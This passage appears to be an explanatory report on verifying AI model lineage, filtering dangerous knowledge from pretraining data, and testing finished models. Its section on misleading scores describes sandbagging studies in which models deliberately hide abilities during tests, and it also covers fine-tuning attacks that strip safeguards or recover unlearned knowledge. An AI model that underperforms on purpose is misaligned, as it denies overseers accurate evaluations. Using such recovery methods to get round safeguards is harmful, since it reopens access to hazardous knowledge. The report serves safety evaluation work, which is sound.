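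Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly (96.4%), according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned model in the test, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, in which developers had either shrunk a model from 12 layers to 4 and halved the width of its layers, or rebuilt its whole vocabulary for a specialised field. Cisco regards these cases as a fundamental limit of comparing weights.

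The test is small given how people are likely to use the kit, which can also scan one unknown model against a database of about 150 base models. Even a perfect score on 56 unrelated pairs would be compatible with a false match rate of about 5%, or seven or eight false matches per scan. The real rate is probably lower because Cisco chose difficult pairs, but a single match is only a reason to investigate. The scan can't identify a parent model that is missing from the database.

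The main obstacle is access, since the kit works only on downloadable weights. Kimi K2.5's weights are open, but Cursor's customers can use Composer 2 only through Cursor, so they couldn't have run the comparison. The clinic could run it if the software company gave it the chatbot's weights.

### Comparing behaviour and looking for watermarks

A tester who can't get the weights can compare how two models respond to the same inputs. VAIL, a company that co-wrote the study by Chang and colleagues, feeds a fixed sequence of tokens into each model and records the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. It uses these to compute a simplified linear description of the model, then reduces that description to a list of numbers it can compare with another model's.

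This method requires the model's logits but not its weights, and many hosted products return only finished text. A customer with only chat access can still send the same questions to the product and a suspected parent model and compare the answers. This evidence is weaker because the product's system prompt and filters also change the answers. Any similarity needs careful calibration, since no theory predicts how often unrelated models will give similar answers.

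A watermark can give firmer evidence if the base-model trainer prepares it in advance. The trainer might teach the model an unusual reply to a secret question, then ask that question to a product it suspects is built on the model. If the trainer chose the reply at random, it can calculate the risk of a false match, as with the canaries that data owners plant in their text. Another kind of watermark leaves a statistical pattern in everything the model writes. Only someone with the secret question or the key to the pattern can run the test, so the clinic would need the trainer's help.

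A missing watermark is weak evidence that a product wasn't built on a particular model, because a fine-tuner may have trained the watermark away. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that people can remove or forge the marks in AI-generated content with fairly simple processing. Someone could also forge a mark to make an innocent developer's product look like a copy.

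### A test on models with known parents

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues tested the weight and behaviour methods on models whose parents were already public, from the chip-maker Nvidia's Nemotron family. According to Nvidia's documentation, some Nemotron models started from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and others from Nvidia's own weights. The researchers wanted to know whether the methods could still detect the Qwen ancestry after Nvidia's training. Two of the four researchers work for Cisco and two for VAIL, so both companies were testing their own tools.

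For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the most similar models in a catalogue were Qwen models. They used Cisco's tool to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184, and VAIL's to find the 100 most similar in a catalogue of 1,159. If the ancestry had not affected similarity, Qwen's share of these models should have been close to its share of the whole catalogue.

| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco: mean (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL: mean (range) |
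|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

On average, models with Qwen ancestry had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue under Cisco's method, and 1.89 times as many under VAIL's. The three groups also came out in the expected order. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, an order this clear arose by chance in none of the shuffles for Cisco's method and in one for VAIL's. These figures probably overstate the certainty, because several models are variants of one another.

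The results for single models are much less reliable. The study does not classify individual models, so it lists no errors, but its ranges show where classification would have gone wrong. Under VAIL's method, at least one model with Qwen ancestry had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. Under Cisco's method, models that started from Qwen and models that started from Nvidia's own weights had the same range, one to five Qwen models among 15 neighbours, so counting neighbours could not have reliably separated the two groups. Pooling all 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalogue gave a result statistically compatible with no Qwen influence.

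The measure may cause part of the weakness. Nemotron models that share a Qwen parent are likely to be each other's neighbours, and the count treats them as Nvidia models. Comparing a product directly with one suspected parent, as in Cisco's test of 111 pairs, avoids this problem.

Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training text, which may also explain the high VAIL figure for Nvidia's own models. They may have picked up some of Qwen's behaviour from that text without using any of its weights. The researchers could not rule out other causes, such as differences between the two catalogues.

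### Signatures and bills of materials

Records distributed with a model could make much of this investigation unnecessary. A publisher can sign a model by computing a hash of the weights file and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, but this check doesn't test how the model behaves.

Fine-tuning produces a new file that no longer matches the original signature. The software company can sign the new file and attach a signed statement that gives the hash of the parent model, but the signature on the statement will be valid even if the company names the wrong parent. A cryptographic proof of the fine-tuning, like those that tie a model to its training data, could reveal a wrong parent because it also commits the company to its starting weights.

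An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model or product. Chang and colleagues suggest it could record the base model, later training and merges, the main datasets, any models that generated or graded training data, the licences, and who can still update the model. For the clinic's chatbot, it would record the base model, the nurses' conversations, and whether another company's model wrote any of them. Like the signed statement, it is an attestation. Cisco points out that people can fake the documentation in model repositories, and that a developer can describe a modified copy as a model it trained from scratch.

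Evidence from 2026 suggests that many developers don't check such records. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* found references to 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe in more than 5,000 open-source projects. The researchers searched 1,156 program files for recurring ways of loading these models, and none of the patterns included a provenance check. Projects that use flagged models are probably less careful than most, and the search would miss anyone who verified a signature by hand. The study also doesn't measure how many publishers sign their models.

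AI bills of materials were still only proposals in Washington. The House committees' recommendations include one, along with a model provenance standard, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

### Who can establish a product's lineage

The base-model trainer knows which weights it started from and which models produced its training text. A fine-tuner can verify which model it downloaded by comparing hashes, but it relies on the trainer's word for anything earlier in the lineage. A deployer that holds the weights can compare them with those of open models, but one that rents a hosted product usually has to accept the supplier's account and can at most require disclosure in the contract.

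Intermediaries sometimes know more than the deployer. Fireworks AI had a commercial record of Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5, while Cursor's customers had only the launch post. A model repository could run a weight comparison on every upload, but this would cover only models whose makers chose to publish them. The dataset builder can add to the record by labelling text it knows came from another model.

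That label matters because training on another model's outputs is much harder to detect than reusing its weights. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" model to imitate it. The student can start from its own random weights and have a different design, so its final weights need not resemble the teacher's. The two may behave alike, but so can models that trained on the same web pages or whose developers tried to score well on the same benchmarks.

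The developer of the teacher model can look for distillation in the requests it receives. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported several such campaigns in February 2026. But a developer can see only the questions and answers, not any training that follows. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that the same requests often have innocent uses. A customer who asks for step-by-step solutions to thousands of science problems might be collecting training data for a rival model or testing a teaching aid.

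Accusations can therefore remain unsettled for a long time. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The accusation doesn't concern Kimi K2.5, the model behind Composer 2, because Kimi K2.5 came out before Claude Fable 5.

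In 2025 a former employee of the French developer Mistral alleged that the company had secretly distilled its latest model from one by the Chinese company DeepSeek and presented the result as its own success with reinforcement learning. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results*, an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, records this only as an allegation. Comparing the two models' weights could not refute the allegation, because distillation need not copy any weights. The best evidence would be Mistral's own training data and logs, which customers cannot inspect.

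## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, and later training mainly changes how they use it, so a product gets most of its knowledge from its base model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier research that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Developers can train a finished model to suppress a subject, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge has usually returned within several hundred steps of further training. Developers can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never learns the subject.

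The dataset builder and the base-model trainer share this work. The builder can filter a collection before publishing it. The trainer then decides which collections to use, in what proportions and in what order, and can filter them again. Only the trainer sees the whole mix, so a builder's filter keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model only if the trainer adds no other data that contains it.

### The filter in Deep Ignorance

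*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of such a filter. The researchers, mainly from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of English web pages, and then on 50 billion tokens for annealing, a final stage that uses a smaller amount of better or more specialised text.

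The researchers did not try to measure whether a model could help anyone build a weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Their filter removed text on the same subjects in three steps:

1. They had a language model read 15,231 research papers on the target subjects and list technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. After dropping terms that were also common in general biology papers, they had a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
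2. They searched every training document for these terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two of them.
3. They passed the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It scored each document in chunks, and the researchers removed the document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

The blocklist needs only a simple text search, and it cleared more than 90% of the documents. It also flags a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. The classifier is used to recover some of the harmless documents that the blocklist flags.

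The study's "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes everything the blocklist flags. That was 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter treats the pretraining data in the same way but sends the flagged annealing documents to the classifier. It removed 4.96% of the annealing documents, so the share of flagged documents that the classifier cleared was

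(9.36 − 4.96) / 9.36 ≈ 47%,

or almost half. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it cleared a document only when it was nearly certain. With a threshold of 0.5 at both stages, the filter removed just 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

Filtering added little to the computation needed for training. The most demanding version, which used the classifier at both stages, added 0.83% and took about a day and a half on 80 chips. About two-thirds of this extra computation went into producing and labelling examples for the classifier. A developer does that work only once, however much text it then filters, so the percentage could be lower for a larger model.

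### Scores on the proxy questions

The researchers first had to deal with a flaw in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately and couldn't compare it with the others.

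| Filter | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, answers rated separately | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

When the filtered models rated each answer separately, they scored about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored nine or ten points above chance. Part of that gap may come from skill at eliminating unlikely answers, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

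Filtering barely reduced general ability. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 percentage points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a single reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

The strong filter removed nearly twice as many annealing documents as the weak one, yet the two models' proxy scores differ by only a point or two, and each model scores higher on one of the two versions of the test. The amount of text a builder removes is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will fail to learn.

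The researchers applied some filter at both stages for every filtered model they compared, so their results don't show what happens when a builder filters the web pages and a trainer then anneals on unfiltered text. This matters in practice because academic papers made up 23% of their annealing mix, and a builder who handled only the web pages would never have seen them.

### Resistance to further training

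Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing subjects. They trained each model on two passes through 24,453 papers about those subjects, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the training throughout, and the researchers reported that this resistance was more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after training.

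Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' proxy scores, but it quickly broke the safeguards added after pretraining. Someone fine-tuning a model could therefore remove those safeguards by accident, while the effects of filtering would remain.

In absolute terms the attack was small. Compared with the original training run, it used

300 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

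as many tokens, and it took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run it could easily run it for longer. They expect suitable text to be the harder thing to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how much work a truly dangerous collection would take, or how well a model would learn from it.

No amount of filtering can stop a model from using information it finds through a search tool. The team tried to strengthen the filter by adding false statements about the subject to the annealing data. This failed, and further training on the false text often raised the filtered models' proxy scores.

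These models were less capable than other open models of their size, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions. The results are good evidence that filtering can work, but they don't show how well it works in a leading model.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole. If an article about growing lettuce indoors contains one sentence about food poisoning, removing that sentence means losing the rest of the article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead label each token and hide only the unwanted ones.

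They tested two ways of filtering out unwanted tokens. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces each token, so the model never sees the original. Loss masking keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens.

Rathi and Radford's models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any measurable dangerous ability, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the closely related knowledge to keep. They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and more than 7,000 when they removed individual tokens. The token-filtered models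 scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Token filtering also damaged biology knowledge less for the same loss of medical knowledge. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

The hard part is labelling the tokens. The word "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term, so the classifier has to read the words on both sides of it. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they deliberately added more errors, the filter quickly weakened. A builder can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but the model then loses more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

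The choice of filtering method also affects the model's later safety training. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering whole documents may therefore make it harder to teach a model when to refuse.

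### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly find that removing the text of a whole scientific field can build a durable safeguard, but that removing toxic language does not reliably make a model polite, and removing a niche scientific topic has not worked well either.

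O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests from almost anywhere, because these require no particular fact. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to have seen such text to recognise it. This explanation fits the results so far but is still a hypothesis. Hacking is a hard case for it, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

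The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering a very large dataset is expensive, and that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the data that remains. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked on an English collection, but web text comes in many languages. Moderators' judgements reflect their own cultures, and the same passage can be harmful in one context and useful in another. Casper and colleagues add that a trainer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

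Recent policy documents express more confidence in filtering. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks it among the most durable defences for open-weight models, though not a complete one. But much of this confidence rests on the same few experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites *Deep Ignorance* for its estimate that filtering resists harmful training ten times better than later defences. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two names on the paper by Casper and colleagues.

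### What developers disclose about their filters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta say they filter pretraining data for harmful content, according to statements cited by O'Brien and colleagues. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these companies had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it did the filtering and tested the result. A year later, Casper and colleagues reported that developers' documentation still often left out how much data was filtered and how much computing power the filtering used.

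OpenAI has published more than most developers about one of its models, the open-weight gpt-oss. The model's documentation states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

OpenAI's own researchers then concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins" (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For gpt-oss, the company had also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without these cuts. After they trained both models further to stop them from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would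 predict.

This comparison mainly tests the halving, since that is the data difference the researchers identify between the two models. Halving is a much weaker measure than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a fact that appears in ten training documents instead of twenty. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show why the statement "we filtered the data" is not very informative without the amount removed and a test of the effect.

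Statements about newer models are vaguer. The GPT-5 documentation says OpenAI uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, which EU law requires, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". A deployer can't tell from this whether OpenAI removed any particular subject.

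A filter may also target material other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model's developers removed personal data and sexual content and will add filters for individual harms later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences, whose developers have left out some viral data.

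### What a filter log proves

A builder or trainer could publish a filter log with the blocklist, the classifier and its threshold, and the number of documents removed from each source. How much an outsider can verify from the log depends on whether they can also get the data.

If both the original dataset and the filter are public, anyone can verify the log by rerunning the filter and comparing the result with the published version. Showing that a particular model was trained on the filtered dataset requires further proof, such as a signed training log.

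If the data is private, as it is at most leading developers, the log is only an attestation. An outside auditor with access to the data could check it, but the clinic and the software company would have to rely on the auditor.

Even an accurate log records only the documents the filter caught. The figures in *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough estimate of how many a good filter misses. At the 0.5 threshold, the filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about 3.9 million. If those were the documents truly on the target subjects, and the blocklist missed roughly another 2%, as it did in testing, about 70,000 relevant documents would remain in the data. The models' low scores suggest that the remaining documents did little harm at that model size, but Casper and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example and may need more thorough filtering.

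An auditor has a fair chance of finding such misses. With 70,000 relevant documents among the 375 million that remained, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.9) ≈ 85%.

Those odds are far better than a buyer's odds of finding an abuse image in LAION-5B. The auditor still needs an expert, or a better classifier than the builder's, to recognise the documents, because the builder's own classifier would repeat its mistakes. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *DETER*, their study of medical knowledge in small models, where one classifier both selected the text to remove and labelled part of the evaluation text.

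Publishing the removed documents would make the log easier to check, but it would also give attackers a ready-made collection on the dangerous subject, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the hardest thing for them to get. The team released its models and filtering code but withheld its filtered pretraining data as a precaution. A developer filtering for real hazards has even more reason to show the removed documents only to trusted auditors.

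### When a later trainer adds unfiltered data

A filter log covers the data only up to the end of pretraining, not the text that a fine-tuner adds later. The effect of that text depends on what it contains. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that unrelated material does little harm. Continued pretraining on a large amount of general web text, which a company might do for innocent reasons, is riskier. If 0.94% of the tokens in such text concern the filtered subjects, the same share as for documents in DCLM, then

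300 million / 0.0094 ≈ 32 billion

tokens of it would contain as much relevant material as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. The material would be less concentrated, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test training on unfiltered web pages, so how much knowledge it would restore is an open question.

Other experiments make filtering look much more fragile. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of tokens most related to medicine from the training data of models with about 1 billion parameters, then trained the models on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens of this further training, the filtered model predicted unseen medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 3,000 times as many tokens.

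Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which can improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to factual questions, which require knowing the facts. The models and subjects also differed. Rathi and Radford, who used a measure like Glarou and Jaggi's, found that undoing a document filter took only about 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing token removal took about 13 times as many. Anyone relying on a claim that a filter is "tamper-resistant" therefore needs to know which measure it refers to. For dangerous knowledge, answering questions correctly is closer to the real concern than predicting text, although neither measures what a person could do with the model's help.

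A trainer can make the knowledge harder to restore by training the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's method, the trainer takes one such step every 50 pretraining steps. For the largest model, this raised the amount of text needed to restore the knowledge from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The trainer needs the removed documents to do this, so the method can't be used if the builder has deleted them all.

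Some developers may want to put the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford propose that a company offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The company could train the missing material back into the filtered model without repeating pretraining. The two models might have similar names and documentation, and a deployer would need to know which one it had received.

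A fine-tuner can at least check the text it adds. The software company could, at little cost, run a blocklist and a classifier over the nurses' conversations before training on them. A blocklist alone would work poorly, because the one in *Deep Ignorance* includes ordinary medical terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies" and could flag many of the conversations that the chatbot needs to learn from.

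## Testing a finished model for dangerous knowledge

A filter log describes what went into a model. Someone who doesn't have the log, or doesn't trust it, can test the finished model instead. There are four main tests, and the later ones give stronger evidence but need more access:

1. Ask the model about the subject and read its answers.
2. Give it a fixed set of proxy questions and compare its score with guessing.
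3. Look for traces of the subject in its internal representations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.
4. Train it further on the subject and measure how quickly the knowledge appears.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see data such as token probabilities and some internal numbers, and fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access covers all of the model's internals.

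| Test | Access needed | Who can run it on an open-weight model | Who can run it on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Black-box | Anyone | Any customer, through the service's filters |
| Proxy questions | Black-box, though token probabilities help | Anyone | Any customer, through the service's filters |
| Reading internal representations | Grey-box or white-box | Anyone with the skill and the computers | The developer and evaluators it admits |
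| Further training | Grey-box or white-box | Anyone with the computers and suitable data | The developer, evaluators it admits and sometimes customers of a fine-tuning service |

The software company that downloaded an open-weight base model for the clinic's chatbot could in principle run all four tests. A clinic that rented a hosted chatbot could run only the first two.

Asking the model questions is the weakest test because testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the result depends heavily on their skill. An expert who gets a dangerous answer has shown that the model has the knowledge, but a deployer's staff who try for an afternoon and get nothing have learned very little.

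### What a score on proxy questions means

A fixed set of questions makes results comparable, and the usual choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions to test their filtered models. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers.

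*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, a component of, or closely related to hazardous knowledge, because publishing truly hazardous questions would help attackers. The paper argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score is harder to interpret, because helping someone build a weapon takes more than knowing the facts in a multiple-choice test.

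A simple model of guessing helps to interpret the scores. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

A score of 40% would then mean that the model can answer about 20% of the questions without guessing. On the biology questions, chance can move the score of a model that only guesses by up to 2.4 percentage points either way, at the 95% confidence level. A model that can answer 3% of them, or about 40 questions, could therefore score much the same as one that guesses every answer. The formula also assumes that the remaining answers are random guesses, so it will overestimate the knowledge of a model that exploits shortcuts, such as choosing the longest answer.

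### When a low score doesn't mean ignorance

A model can score badly on questions it could answer, and the simplest reason is that it refuses to answer them. If the tester marks refusals as wrong, a model with strict safety training will appear to lack knowledge that it has.

A model might also give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team tried to identify those two. Using questions and readings of the models' internals, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Further training was more informative. A single worked example brought both hiding models back to full performance, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.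 Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training before relying on a test score, whether or not they suspect sandbagging, but only someone who can train the model can do so.

Unlearning can produce a third kind of misleading score, because it may suppress a model's answers without removing the underlying knowledge. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a paper for a 2027 conference, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya applied different unlearning methods to copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The original scored 69% on the WMDP biology questions. Two of the unlearned copies, one made with RMU and the other with SimNPO, scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give.

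The researchers then tried several ways to extract the answers and recorded each copy's highest score. The RMU copy rose only to 28%, but the SimNPO copy reached 60%. By the guessing formula, the SimNPO copy could now answer about 47% of the questions without guessing, up from about 1%. The original could answer 59%, so most of the knowledge was still in the SimNPO copy.

The technique that recovered the knowledge needed the model's weights. With conversation alone, the SimNPO copy stayed at 25%, so a customer of a hosted service would have seen no sign of a problem. Conversation often recovered less than the weight-based technique, but not always. One unlearned copy of another model, Zephyr, reached 54% through conversation and 49% through the weight-based technique.

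The RMU copy's low score can be explained by broader damage to the model's knowledge. Its score on a general exam fell from 60% to 40%. On 100 safe biology questions close to the removed subject, it fell from 100% to 26%, so the method also damaged much of the model's knowledge of harmless biology. A language model wrote those 100 questions and no human biologist checked them, but a drop that large is hard to dismiss. Tests for missing knowledge should also cover nearby subjects, because a model that knows little biology of any kind will also appear ignorant of dangerous biology.

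### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for several different aims. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. Let D be the full training data and F the part to forget. An unlearned model should then be nearly indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on D without F. More formally,

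distance(unlearned model, model retrained without F) ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between the range of models that each procedure could produce. The distance can refer to the models' weights or to their behaviour.

Auditors need the retrained model as a reference for what a successful result looks like, because the lowest score on questions about F is not always the best. A model that never saw F may still answer some of these questions because it learned the same facts elsewhere or worked them out. A model that refuses every question about F would score zero but would differ clearly from the retrained one.

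By this definition, Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of suppressed capability rather than unlearning, because it measures whether a model answers fewer questions and doesn't specify which training documents should have lost their influence. Suppression that lasts might be enough for someone worried about weapons. But a supplier that says it has "removed" knowledge can't support that claim with a test of answers alone.

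Retraining a large model is impractical for anyone but the base-model trainer, but researchers can do it at a smaller scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this for dangerous knowledge by training models with and without the documents they filtered out.

### Two audits of unlearned models

Two audits from 2026 tested for what unlearning had left behind or changed. Both used harmless data, such as profiles of invented authors, so their figures measure how well unlearning methods work in general rather than dangerous knowledge.

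Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined the internal representations of models before and after unlearning. They asked how well a simple classifier could use those numbers to tell whether a text belonged to the data that the model was supposed to forget. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. They divided the information in the original model into two parts:

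information in the original model = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

Unlearned knowledge is found only in the original model. Residual knowledge is found in both the original and unlearned models, so less of it is better.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge ranged from 0.41 bits after the least effective of five unlearning methods to 0.08 bits after the most effective (RMU). A model retrained without the data had only 0.002 bits. Tests of the models' outputs missed some differences in residual knowledge. On a Gemma model, two methods scored the same on a standard output test, but one left 0.23 bits and the other 0.13. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to attack, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71.

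These figures are better for ranking methods than for measuring exact amounts. The two parts should add up to the same total for every method, because the original model is the same, but for Llama they add up to 0.63 bits for one method and 0.89 for another. The technique gives only a lower bound on residual knowledge, so a high figure is good evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one doesn't establish that it worked.

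Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, asked whether a provider could give a user evidence that it had honoured a request to delete their data. Their measure compares how likely the original and unlearned models are to produce the same answer:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)].

A large G means that unlearning made the answer much less likely. If G is large for the deleted data and close to zero for everything else, the provider has evidence that unlearning affected the right material. Calculating G requires the models from before and after unlearning, so a company that downloads only the finished model can't calculate it.

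The researchers judged eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: forgetting the requested data, keeping other abilities, producing a clear difference in G, and not revealing to outsiders which data had been deleted. No method met all four. Eight produced a clear difference in G, but only one kept the model's other abilities well enough to pass.

Tiwary and colleagues' proposed remedy shows how little such an audit can prove about dangerous knowledge. They train the unlearned model directly to increase G on the deleted data. When a user asks a question, the original model drafts an answer, and the system rejects the draft if its G is too high. This improved the results on their criteria, but the original model stays in use with all its knowledge intact. That may be acceptable for a privacy request, but someone who obtained the original weights would still have the knowledge. A provider that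 knows which statistic an auditor will use can also train its model to score well on that statistic.

### A filtered model of DNA

Further training is the most demanding test because it shows whether knowledge is absent or merely hard to see. Models trained on filtered data have not always passed it. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses" (quoted in Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*).

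*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the exclusion worked. Its framework, BioRiskEval, has three tests. The first measures how well a model predicts the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans. The second compares the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, and the third does the same for virulence, or how severe a disease a virus causes. The researchers ran the tests before and after training the model further on viral data. For mutations and virulence, they also tried to read predictions from the model's internal representations.

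| Test | Model as released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting viral sequences | Worse than on harmless DNA | As good as on harmless DNA for close relatives of the new training data, but little or no gain for more distant ones |
| Effects of mutations, from the model's output | Correlation of 0.034 | Correlation of 0.164 |
| Effects of mutations, from internal representations | Correlation of 0.159 | Almost unchanged |
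| Virulence, from internal representations | Correlation of 0.46 | About 5% higher |

The mutation results cast the most doubt on the filter. The released model's output showed almost no knowledge of the effects of mutations in these viruses, as its developers had reported. But predictions made from its internal representations, before any further training, were nearly as good as those its output gave after further training. The filter had therefore reduced what the model expressed more than what it had learned.

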